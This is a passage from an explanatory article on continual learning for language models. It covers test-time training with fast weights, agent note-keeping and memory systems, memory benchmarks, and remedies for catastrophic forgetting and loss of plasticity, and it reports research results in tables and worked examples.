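| w = 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| w = 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Starting from 0 is much worse for a frozen model but better for one that learns. The learning model is already right for the first kind of document, and one step takes it to 3 for the second.

TTT-E2E finds its starting weights by meta-learning, which means training a model to learn well. During training, it treats each sequence like a user's text, updating the weights one batch at a time and recording the loss on each batch before training on it. An outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to lower this loss, which requires computing gradients through the updates. In a small experiment on a transformer without attention, updates from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, but with meta-learned starting weights the model did almost as well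 as a transformer with full attention.

### What TTT-E2E gains and loses

The largest models in the study had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. The researchers used books, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, to compare TTT-E2E with full attention and several alternatives that need less computation. TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention at every length. Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and sliding-window attention without updates fell behind full attention as the context grew. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token context 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because its computation per token doesn't depend on the length of the text.

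TTT-E2E already has some of its advantage over full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when the two models perform the same computation with different weights. That part of the advantage doesn't come from storing text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the next batch, because later updates will prepare the model for what follows, while a frozen model's weights have to suit the whole text. Later in the text, the updates keep TTT-E2E from falling behind as the sliding-window model does.

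A lower average loss doesn't mean the model can recall a particular fact. To test recall, the researchers hid a pass-key in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for it.

| Context length (tokens) | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sliding window, no updates | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
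| Share of the text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The last row, calculated from the window size, almost exactly matches the TTT-E2E results. The model apparently found the pass-key when it was still in the window and almost never otherwise, so the fast weights added nothing. The researchers attribute this to compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant. Gradient steps on a novel can capture its style and subject, which help predict thousands of later tokens, but one random number helps predict almost nothing until someone asks for it. This is a serious weakness for contracts or medical records, where a single figure can matter most.

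TTT-E2E is also slow to train at short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, the length developers usually use for most pre-training, it took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention, although at 128,000 tokens it trained 1.2 times as fast. Training requires computing gradients of gradients, so it can't use the standard fast software for attention. Tandon and colleagues think developers could convert an ordinary pre-trained transformer late in training, but they left this for future work.

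The model also trains on its own output. After writing about 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on them and continues with the changed weights, which could reinforce mistakes in the same way as the aTTT agent's repeated actions. In a limited test with 8,000 generated tokens, a separate language model assigned higher probability to this model's text than to the full-attention model's. The researchers also read about 20 samples, which looked reasonable. But the study tested only base models continuing books, not chatbots or agents, which might fail in ways that continuing a novel would not reveal.

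### Adding fast weights to existing models

TTT-E2E needs its own pre-training, so developers can't just switch it on in a model they already have. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the last matrix of the model's existing MLPs as the fast weights, which it updates after each chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens. The model still needs further training to make good use of the updates, but it doesn't need a new architecture.

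The target is a learned mixture of upcoming tokens. Suppose a novel mentions "Captain Ahab" early on, and "Captain" appears again much later. A memory that stored the following token under "Captain" would return "Ahab", which helps predict the next word, whereas one that stored each token under its own key would only return "Captain". Each chunk's update affects only later chunks, so the model never has access to a token before predicting it.

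In-Place TTT uses plain addition instead of the delta rule, so it has no error term to stop a repeated fact from overshooting. But plain addition lets the computer calculate the updates for all chunks at once and add them up. With the delta rule, each error depends on the weights left by the previous update.

Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B the same additional training on about 35 billion tokens, one with fast weights and one without. They tested both on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts. Fast weights raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it slightly at 4,000, from 96.6% to 96.1%. The model kept its original attention layers, so it could still look up exact details, but those layers still required as much computation as before. Here the fast weights supplement attention, whereas in TTT-E2E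 they replace most of it.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) later trained In-Place TTT and their own method, TTT-NTP, on the same data. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, they report that In-Place TTT did no better on RULER than the original released models. This is compatible with the result from Feng and colleagues, who compared their model with one that had received the same extra training, not with the released version. If the extra training in the later study lowered the scores, fast weights may only have made up for the loss.

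In TTT-NTP, the target for each token is the vector that enters the same MLP at the next token. Attention has added information from the whole preceding text to this vector, so it contains more information than the next word alone. The method raised the scores of four released models by 2.9 to 4.1 percentage points, averaged over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On LongBench-v2, a benchmark of questions about real documents, it raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 5.6 points.

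When a user submits a prompt, TTT-NTP changes each fast-weight matrix once before the model answers. It calculates the change with ridge regression, which Akyürek and colleagues showed transformers can imitate internally. To save time, it fits the change to at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. Earlier tokens can affect the fast weights only through attention.

Two other variants from 2026 address what is worth storing. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model select the relevant passages and then trains it on only those. The selection takes extra time on short texts, but on long texts the method needs less compute than comparable ones.

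In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) change the outer training instead. Next-token prediction rarely requires a model to recall an old fact, so they add questions that come at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes of state after the relevant event. If a key in a story is put in the pantry and later moved to the bedroom, the model has to answer "bedroom" when asked long afterwards where it is. To do this, it has to overwrite the old location and then protect the new one from interference.

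They compared this with the same training without questions, and tested both on BABILong, which scatters a few relevant facts through a long text. The score rose from 25.6% to 31.1% for LaCT, a model with nonlinear fast weights, and from 21.2% to 22.5% for DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule. The DeltaNet gain could be due to chance. Kim and Kothari can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the delay and how much from practice at answering questions. Even after this training, LaCT answered only 19.6% of questions correctly when the text was 8,000 tokens long.

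### What happens when the sequence ends

These systems normally discard what they stored when they finish a text. TTT-NTP, for example, restores the original matrix after each answer. If TTT-E2E reads the same 128,000-token manual on Monday and Tuesday, it makes about 128 updates each time, starting from the same weights. Tandon and colleagues compare the fast weights to long-term memory and the attention window to short-term memory, but the updates to the fast weights last only until the text ends.

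These models blur the line between training and inference because they take gradient steps, or use close substitutes, while they answer a user. They don't keep what they learn, so the next user gets the model that the developer released. Tandon and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot that its developer retrains every hour on news from the internet. That chatbot changes over time but is the same for everyone at any given moment, while a model with fast weights is different for every text.

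The reset isn't always an advantage. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot that learned from video of its workstation and improved much more when its developers left out the reset. Successive images of one workstation are similar, so what the robot learned from earlier images still applied to later ones. But a language model may read a contract for one user and a poem for the next. Without a reset, it would read the poem with weights adjusted to the contract. Its updates on the poem would also interfere with what it had stored about the contract, just as the second key in the delta-rule example changed what the first one returned.

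## Keeping lessons after a task ends, in notes or in weights

Most systems with fast weights erase them when a text ends, so lessons that should last longer must be stored elsewhere. The system can write them down as text to read later, or train them into weights that it doesn't reset. Weight updates take up no room in the context, but they need suitable training data, and models often learn surprisingly little from raw experience.

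### Keeping notes without losing them

*CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent that improved from one trial to the next by revising a text memory while its weights stayed fixed. On repeated trials in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it scored 23 percentage points higher than Reflexion, an agent that writes reflections on its own failures. This memory also raised CLIN's first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

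The simplest way to maintain such notes is to have the model rewrite the whole file after each task, but this can destroy them. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked an agent that did this on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email and a file system. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

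The paper's method, ACE, keeps a list of short entries and never rewrites the whole file. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, one for how often it helped and one for how often it did harm. One frozen model plays three roles, with a different prompt for each.

1. The Generator attempts a task with the list in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
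3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or corrected entries.
4. Ordinary code merges them into the list, updates the counters and removes entries that mean nearly the same thing.

Suppose entry 14 reads, "The payments app returns 20 results per page, so keep requesting pages until one comes back empty." If the app changes to 50 results per page, the Curator can correct that entry without changing the other 200.

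DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% on AppWorld without notes and 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier note-keeping method. With ACE, it averaged 56.1% starting from an empty list and 59.5% starting from a list built on separate training tasks. ACE was not given the correct answers and learned from signals such as whether its code ran.

Where no such signal exists, the notes can make performance worse. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in company filings, the model scored 70.7% without notes. ACE raised this to 76.7% when the Reflector had the correct labels, but lowered it to 67.3% without them. Training without a checker has the same weakness.

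Caching makes long notes much cheaper to use. In a test with GPT-5.1, it covered 91.8% of the input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6%.

Many systems with large collections of notes search for the entries closest in meaning to the current task and add only those to the context. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* reports that a repair rule that helped with one family of tasks caused losses when the agent retrieved it for every family. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents should also discard notes. With a strong model and clean records of household tasks, most retention rules did about as well as keeping everything. When the researchers added unreliable entries, keeping everything did worse, and a rule that removed the lowest-rated entries maintained the success rate with half the memory.

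### Teaching a model to write its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that fine-tuning a model on the text of a single passage, the obvious way to put it into the model's weights, barely works. Their method, SEAL, has the model write better training material, called a self-edit, and rewards the model when the material proves useful.

1. The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it.
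2. A program trains a LoRA adapter on the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program compares several self-edits for the same passage, and further training makes the model more likely to write like the best one.

For a passage about a library that opened in 1911 and moved 40 years later, for example, a useful self-edit might add that the library moved in 1951. Training on this sentence prepares the model for a question about the year of the move, which the passage doesn't give directly.

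The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The researchers sampled five self-edits for each of 50 passages and repeated the process twice. They had tried GRPO, but it was unstable, so they fine-tuned the model on its best self-edits. They then tested it on new passages, either one at a time or with 200 in a single training run.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
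|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications from the SEAL-trained model | 47.0% | 43.8% |

For a single passage, restating the content added about 6 points over using the passage alone, and learning to restate it well added another 7. With 200 passages, the learned skill added less than 3 points, and most of the gain came from restating. Even 47% is modest, because keeping the text in the context would presumably have produced better answers. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model could already understand its passages when they were in the context.

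SEAL can also choose how to train. On visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the model selected ways to transform the examples, such as rotating them, and settings such as the learning rate. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it learned to make these choices. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a small model could solve them with the right settings.

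The method takes a lot of compute because scoring each self-edit means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage during the reward stage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits in sequence, the model gradually got worse on earlier passages, an example of catastrophic forgetting.

### Moving notes into weights

An agent can also keep notes first and train on them later. In context distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, has the notes in its context, while another copy, the student, is trained without them until it behaves as if it had read the notes.

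Suppose an agent has noted that a shop's database stores electronics prices in cents. With the note, the model converts the price correctly with probability 0.9, and without it, with probability 0.2. One common measure of the gap is the KL divergence from the earlier sections:

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36

As training raises the student's probability towards 0.9, the gap shrinks to zero, and the agent can drop the note from its context. Unlike a reward at the end of an attempt, the comparison gives the student feedback on every token. But the student also learns any mistakes in the note.

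The student may also copy behaviour that only makes sense with access to the notes. In the study of four environments described earlier, Mirtaheri and colleagues tested SDPO, a method in which the teacher sees a successful attempt at the task or, failing that, feedback on the student's own attempt. The agent's mean success rate fell from 28.8% to 27.1% with SDPO, whereas GRPO alone raised it to 37.0%. SDPO improved performance on ScienceWorld but greatly reduced it on AppWorld. On database tasks, agents trained with SDPO ran fewer exploratory queries before answering. The researchers suggest that the teacher's extra information favours actions that skip exploration, which the student still needs.

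Some researchers compare periodic consolidation to sleep. The analogy comes from the theory of complementary learning systems, in which one part of the brain quickly records individual events and another slowly learns what they have in common, partly through replay during sleep. *UniMem* (2026) applies the theory to agents that face a mixed stream of tasks with no marked boundaries. It argues that neither notes nor weights alone can both take in new lessons quickly and preserve old ones, so it combines them.

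An agent could follow a similar schedule by keeping notes during the day and training an adapter on them at night. Developers could then test the new adapter on old and new tasks, and delete the notes only if it passed. Until then, the agent would rely on its notes for anything too recent to be in the weights. This is slower than updating after every task, but it leaves time to catch a bad update before anyone uses it.

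### TIMA: a memory outside the main model

*TIMA* (Sui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps lessons in the weights of a small added memory model, the Internalizer, and leaves the main model's weights unchanged. In the paper's tests, the Internalizer has 1.5 billion weights, most of them fixed. At each turn, it takes in the task and the latest exchange with the environment and produces eight memory tokens, vectors that the main model processes like words although they don't correspond to any text. After the agent reasons and acts, a gradient step changes the Internalizer so that the main model would have given that reasoning and action a higher probability.

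The update doesn't check whether the action worked. The only filter is the main model's confidence, measured by the average entropy E of its output. Each turn gets the weight

exp(E₀ − E) if E is below the threshold E₀, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 1.0, a turn with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, one at 0.9 gets 1.11, and one at 1.2 has no effect. After a short warm-up, the threshold is the median entropy so far, so about half the turns have no effect.

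A bank stores several Internalizers, and the program picks the one whose past tasks most resemble the new task. The researchers filled the bank in advance with 20 Internalizers for each benchmark, using 300 successful attempts. The program updates copies and leaves the originals unchanged.

| Memory for Qwen2.5-7B | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 48.4% |
| A-Mem (text notes) | 54.9% |
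| TIMA without updates during the test | 56.9% |
| MemGen (a trained memory, fixed during use) | 59.3% |
| TIMA | 61.3% |

The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and questions that require several facts. About two-thirds of TIMA's improvement over no memory came from the prepared bank, and the rest came from learning during the test. TIMA completed 78.1% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 76.3% for MemGen and 51.8% for A-Mem.

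The confidence filter also protected earlier lessons. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.7% after four further rounds of updates, but from 44.7% to 36.9% when the filter was off. The filter can't block mistakes the model is confident about, so TIMA, like the aTTT agent, could reinforce a useless action and carry that habit into later tasks. Sui and colleagues also tested only models with 3 and 7 billion weights, which may be poor at using text notes.

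### Measuring whether experience helps

Developers of memory systems usually choose their own tasks and comparisons, which makes it hard to tell which approach works best. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test in which experience should help. Each of its six domains is a sequence of problems with a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through them. A different benchmark with a similar name, CL-bench, tests how well a model learns from material supplied in its context.

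| Domain | Sequence | Hidden structure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Code layout, test commands, project conventions | Correct fixes in few steps |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Obscure column names, units, differences between tables | Correct answers after few queries |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | 13 channels, some silent for long periods | Reporting the full set of channels |
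| Disease forecasting | 20 reports from five studies of a fictional disease | Factors that predict survival across all the studies | Beating the study's overall average |
| Poker | 120 hands | Fixed strategies of three kinds of opponent | Winning chips |
| Sales forecasting | 12 annual forecasts for a furniture shop | Growth rates by product and city | Accurate forecasts |

Two or three specialists reviewed each domain to check that the tasks were realistic and that earlier problems held useful lessons for later ones. In the database task, a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 allowed queries that the agent used. An agent that needs three queries to find the right column scores 0.80, while one that remembers the column and needs only one query scores 0.93. After question 20, the database changes. For instance, the old price column for electronics remains, but current prices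 are in a new one, so an agent that relies on its notes can get a plausible wrong answer.

A strong model may score well without learning anything, so the researchers also run each system with its memory reset before every problem. The main measure of learning is

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that improves from 0.4 to 0.6 on a task with a maximum score of 1 has a gain of 33%, and so does one that improves from 0.7 to 0.8, because each gains a third of the points it could still have gained. A separate figure, the reward, measures overall performance with the same formula, but uses the score of GPT-5.4 without memory as the starting point for every system.

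Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems, and the one with both the highest reward (22.3%) and the highest gain (25.4%) was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest form of memory, which leaves the whole history in the context. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gives somewhat different figures for the same 12 systems, and in late 2026 it still included no newer models.

| Model | Memory | Reward | Gain | Cost of one run |
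|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code (shortens long histories) | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 (retrieves ten stored memories) | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
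| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex (shortens long histories) | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 18.3% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 9.2% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15 |

The result is less clear-cut within a single model. GPT-5.4 improved more with Mem0 than with the full history, but scored lower overall with Mem0 because that setup started from a lower score without memory. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad was better on both measures. The paper's margins of error are as large as 9 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that dedicated memory systems showed no consistent advantage over keeping the full history, and that some were much worse.

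The choice of comparison may partly explain why ACE did badly here after doing well on AppWorld. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent that kept a full record of its own attempts. When Mirtaheri and colleagues tried that on one group of AppWorld tasks with a much smaller model, replaying successful attempts raised the success rate from 57.7% to 78.2%. A full history keeps details that a summary drops before anyone knows which will matter, so the model can still use them later.

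The benchmark's length also favours keeping full histories, because a long context can hold much or all of what happened in a sequence of at most 120 problems. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last far longer, and an agent with years of records would have to summarise or select. They did not test any method that updates weights.

Even the best systems achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often held on to early false beliefs after feedback contradicted them. The best system learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in software repair, poker or disease forecasting, where misleading correlations seem to have hindered it.

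### Retaining old lessons and adapting to new ones

A single gain figure may not show whether a system remembers well or adapts quickly. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by measuring gains after conditions change, such as when a system faces a new poker opponent. They use the gain on the first problem after a change to measure retention, because the system has had no feedback on the new conditions yet, and the gain on later problems to measure adaptation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at retention but adapted less well than Claude Code and systems with full histories. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no retention.

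*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares agent memory designs on two kinds of task sequence. In the controlled kind, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. The ordinary kind combines tasks without that guarantee. Across coding, research and reasoning tasks, the designs differed clearly in how well they adapted on the controlled sequences, but barely on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. A memory system can therefore look useless because the test tasks have too little in common, and one that helps on related tasks may still do harm on others.

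*ContinualSkillBench* found similarly uneven results. It has five domains, each with 100 linked tasks of increasing difficulty. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain.

### Are lasting weight updates necessary?

New employees often become useful only after months of being corrected and learning small things about how a workplace runs. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that current models can't accumulate experience this way because nothing connects the information in their context to the knowledge in their weights. It compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. It also notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the lack of continual learning first among his reasons for doubting that human-level AI is close.

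The Chinese company DeepSeek may also give the problem high priority. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in which he calls continual learning a major unsolved problem and a step towards artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. A Chinese newspaper said it came from an investor meeting in May 2026 and that an institution involved in the investment considered it credible. The English version doesn't identify the speakers and includes a warning about possible errors.

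The blogger HunterJay argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The approach combines long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation, all of which developers already use. It needs no theoretical breakthrough, and people can read what the system has stored. HunterJay concedes that models can misuse their notes. In the blogger's experience, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note at the start of its context, while Claude ignored it. HunterJay predicts that such problems will fade as models improve, and that the approach will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. The blogger is fairly confident of the main claim but says the post is not based on a thorough review of the research.

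Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that language models can learn as humanity has over thousands of years, inventing new fields and building further fields on top of them with no outside teacher. If they can, he argues, they will have to keep updating their weights, because models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas that are unlike anything in their training data. A system that relied on context alone would have to work with centuries of such ideas without having any of them in its weights.

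The disagreement is about reasoning as well as storage. If a new concept depends on three others, each of those depends on three more, and so on for five levels, understanding it could require 363 definitions. These would easily fit in a context of a million tokens. It is harder to know whether a model can reason fluently with hundreds of concepts it has only just read about, or whether it needs practice that changes its weights. Both sides could be right, because HunterJay's claim is about ordinary jobs, where most of the necessary concepts are already in the weights and the new information consists of names, preferences and local procedures.

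For ordinary jobs, the evidence so far mostly supports notes. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, every way of replaying past attempts beat GRPO alone on average. But on the longest sequence, 44 database tasks, GRPO alone (33.1%) was level with the best form of replay (32.7%). The researchers also cite an experiment where weight updates beat learning in context on an adversarial instruction-following task. Both sides of the dispute can accept that agents should learn from their own attempts and the results, a principle Mirtaheri and colleagues trace partly to a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton.

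None of these experiments tests Byrnes's claim. In all of them, people designed the hidden structure or took it from existing software, and a capable model that found it could describe it in a few pages. A test would need an agent to invent concepts, use them to invent others, and continue until its notes described a subject absent from its original weights.

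## Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

An agent that kept building new concepts into its weights, as Byrnes thinks it would have to, would need a very long series of updates. Such a series tends to cause both catastrophic forgetting, where training on something new damages a network's existing skills, and loss of plasticity, where the network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. Forgetting can appear within a thousand gradient steps, while loss of plasticity usually takes far longer, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

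### Why a gradient step damages old skills

A network uses the same weights for many tasks. A gradient step changes every weight that affects the answer to the new example, and the loss on that example doesn't measure error on older tasks. Suppose a model has two weights. Its answer to an old question is the first weight, and the right answer is 1. Its answer to a new question is the sum of both weights, and the right answer is 3. The table shows one gradient step on half the squared error for the new question, with a learning rate of 0.5.

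| | Weights | Old answer (should be 1) | New answer (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After the step | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| A solution that suits both | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |

The step fixes the new answer and breaks the old one, although the model could have fit both. It changes the two weights equally because they affect the new answer equally. Overlapping keys in a fast-weight memory interfere with each other for the same reason.

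A language model can lose much of what it knew when it learns new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights cut the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, by 89%. The score measures how closely the words of each answer match the correct one.

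### Why a network stops learning

Many networks use units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. If training moves a unit's weights so far that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0. A small change to its incoming weights then doesn't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and training leaves them as they are. The unit stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers make its total positive again for some inputs.

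Weights also tend to grow during long training. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth, but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth, so a network with large weights needs more steps to change its behaviour. Units also become similar, which leaves fewer distinct features for new learning to build on.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed how much of its ability to learn a network can lose in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They paired classes from a set of 1,000 in the ImageNet picture database to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. Forgetting earlier tasks couldn't lower the scores, because each test covered only the two classes the network had just trained on.

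The networks got up to 88% of the test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they were close to the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some were below it. The main results are averages of 30 runs. The researchers also tried many architectures and settings, which affected when the decline began but seldom prevented it. Adam, dropout and normalization, all standard tools for training networks, made the decline worse.

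In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 classes of image, then 10, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old classes. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

A network can lose plasticity even when its task stays the same. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive. A reinforcement learner's behaviour determines what data it gets, so its training data shifts as it learns, even when its surroundings stay the same.

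### Loss of plasticity in language models

These networks were small and mostly processed images. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the tables that represent tokens. They trained the models on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, for up to 48 cycles with fresh text each time. After each cycle, they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

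Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. This began right after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens, for the 83-million-weight model. Larger models also benefited more from the other languages before they began to decline. The decline started later in larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubles the training it can take before declining. The models also lost plasticity when the mix of languages stayed constant.

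The largest of these models is still far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and the trend implies that a chatbot would keep its ability to learn for much longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect even large models to lose it eventually. They found growing weights, inactive units and attention heads that had stopped doing useful work, but no single cause that would suggest a fix.

### Replaying old data

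The oldest remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight example, the old question has no effect on the first step, because the model still answers it correctly. That step changes the model's answer to the old question to 2. The resulting error then moves the first weight back, and further steps on both questions lead to the solution (1, 2).

Replay works well but takes more computation as experience accumulates. If a model receives one batch of data a month and rehearses all the earlier batches each time, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 batches in the first year instead of 12. Developers can rehearse only a sample, but they have to decide what to include. Lin and colleagues point out that this choice is delicate for language models, which go through several rounds of training for different purposes. A sample of web text might preserve a model's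 knowledge while its ability to follow instructions decays.

The old data may also be unavailable, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes. A company that adapts an open model usually doesn't have the text its developer trained it on. Some methods have the model produce substitutes for that data. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes one such method, ReCL, which uses the model as its own memory of earlier data. These substitutes can preserve only what the model still knows when it produces them.

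### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

loss = loss on new data + λ/2 × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the model's predictions on the old task. A program estimates Fᵢ by squaring the slope of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to that weight, then averaging over old examples.

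In the two-weight example, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, because the old answer doesn't depend on the second weight. The penalty therefore holds only the first weight in place, and the lowest loss is at (1, 2), where both answers are right. In real networks, weights often matter to both tasks. For those weights, a large λ blocks the new learning, while a small one allows the network to forget the old task.

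EWC has to store the old value and the importance of every weight, which comes to 14 billion extra numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. The importance estimates also become less reliable as the weights move away from their old values.

### Separate adapters and small updates

Developers can also give each task its own adapter and freeze it after training. Later training then can't overwrite old skills, but the number of adapters grows with each new task. The system also has to recognise which adapter a request needs, and training one adapter doesn't help with tasks that use another.

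A single adapter that keeps learning is much more prone to forgetting, because all tasks share it. In the trivia experiment, training one LoRA adapter lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 71%, not much better than the 89% drop from full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites another advantage of LoRA, that it better preserves the variety of a model's outputs.

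Their own method, sparse memory fine-tuning, changes very few weights at a time. They replaced one MLP in the middle of the network with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses at most 128. Updating every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The program therefore gives each slot the score

share of this batch's lookups × log( / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

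and updates only the 500 slots with the highest scores. The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary pre-training text. A slot that accounts for 1% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 background batches scores 0.01 × log(1) = 0, so it stays fixed. One with only 0.1% of the lookups that appears in 9 background batches scores 0.001 × log(1,001/10) = 0.0046, so it is a better place to store the fact.

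With this method, the model learned at least as many of the trivia facts, and its NaturalQuestions score dropped by only 11%. In a second test, the model read 1,824 Wikipedia passages one at a time. It answered questions about them as well as the models trained by the other two methods, and forgot much less. The comparison is imperfect because the model with the memory started from a higher score and used a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. But it still forgot less when all three methods used the same optimizer.

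The main drawback is that the model needs memory layers, which most models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, models given full fine-tuning learned little and got much worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both studies mainly taught models facts. Learning a new skill, such as programming in an unfamiliar language, might require changes to many more parts of the model.

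### Resetting unused units

None of these remedies revives an inactive unit. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, does so by adding one operation to ordinary training. For each unit, the program keeps a running average of

usefulness = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

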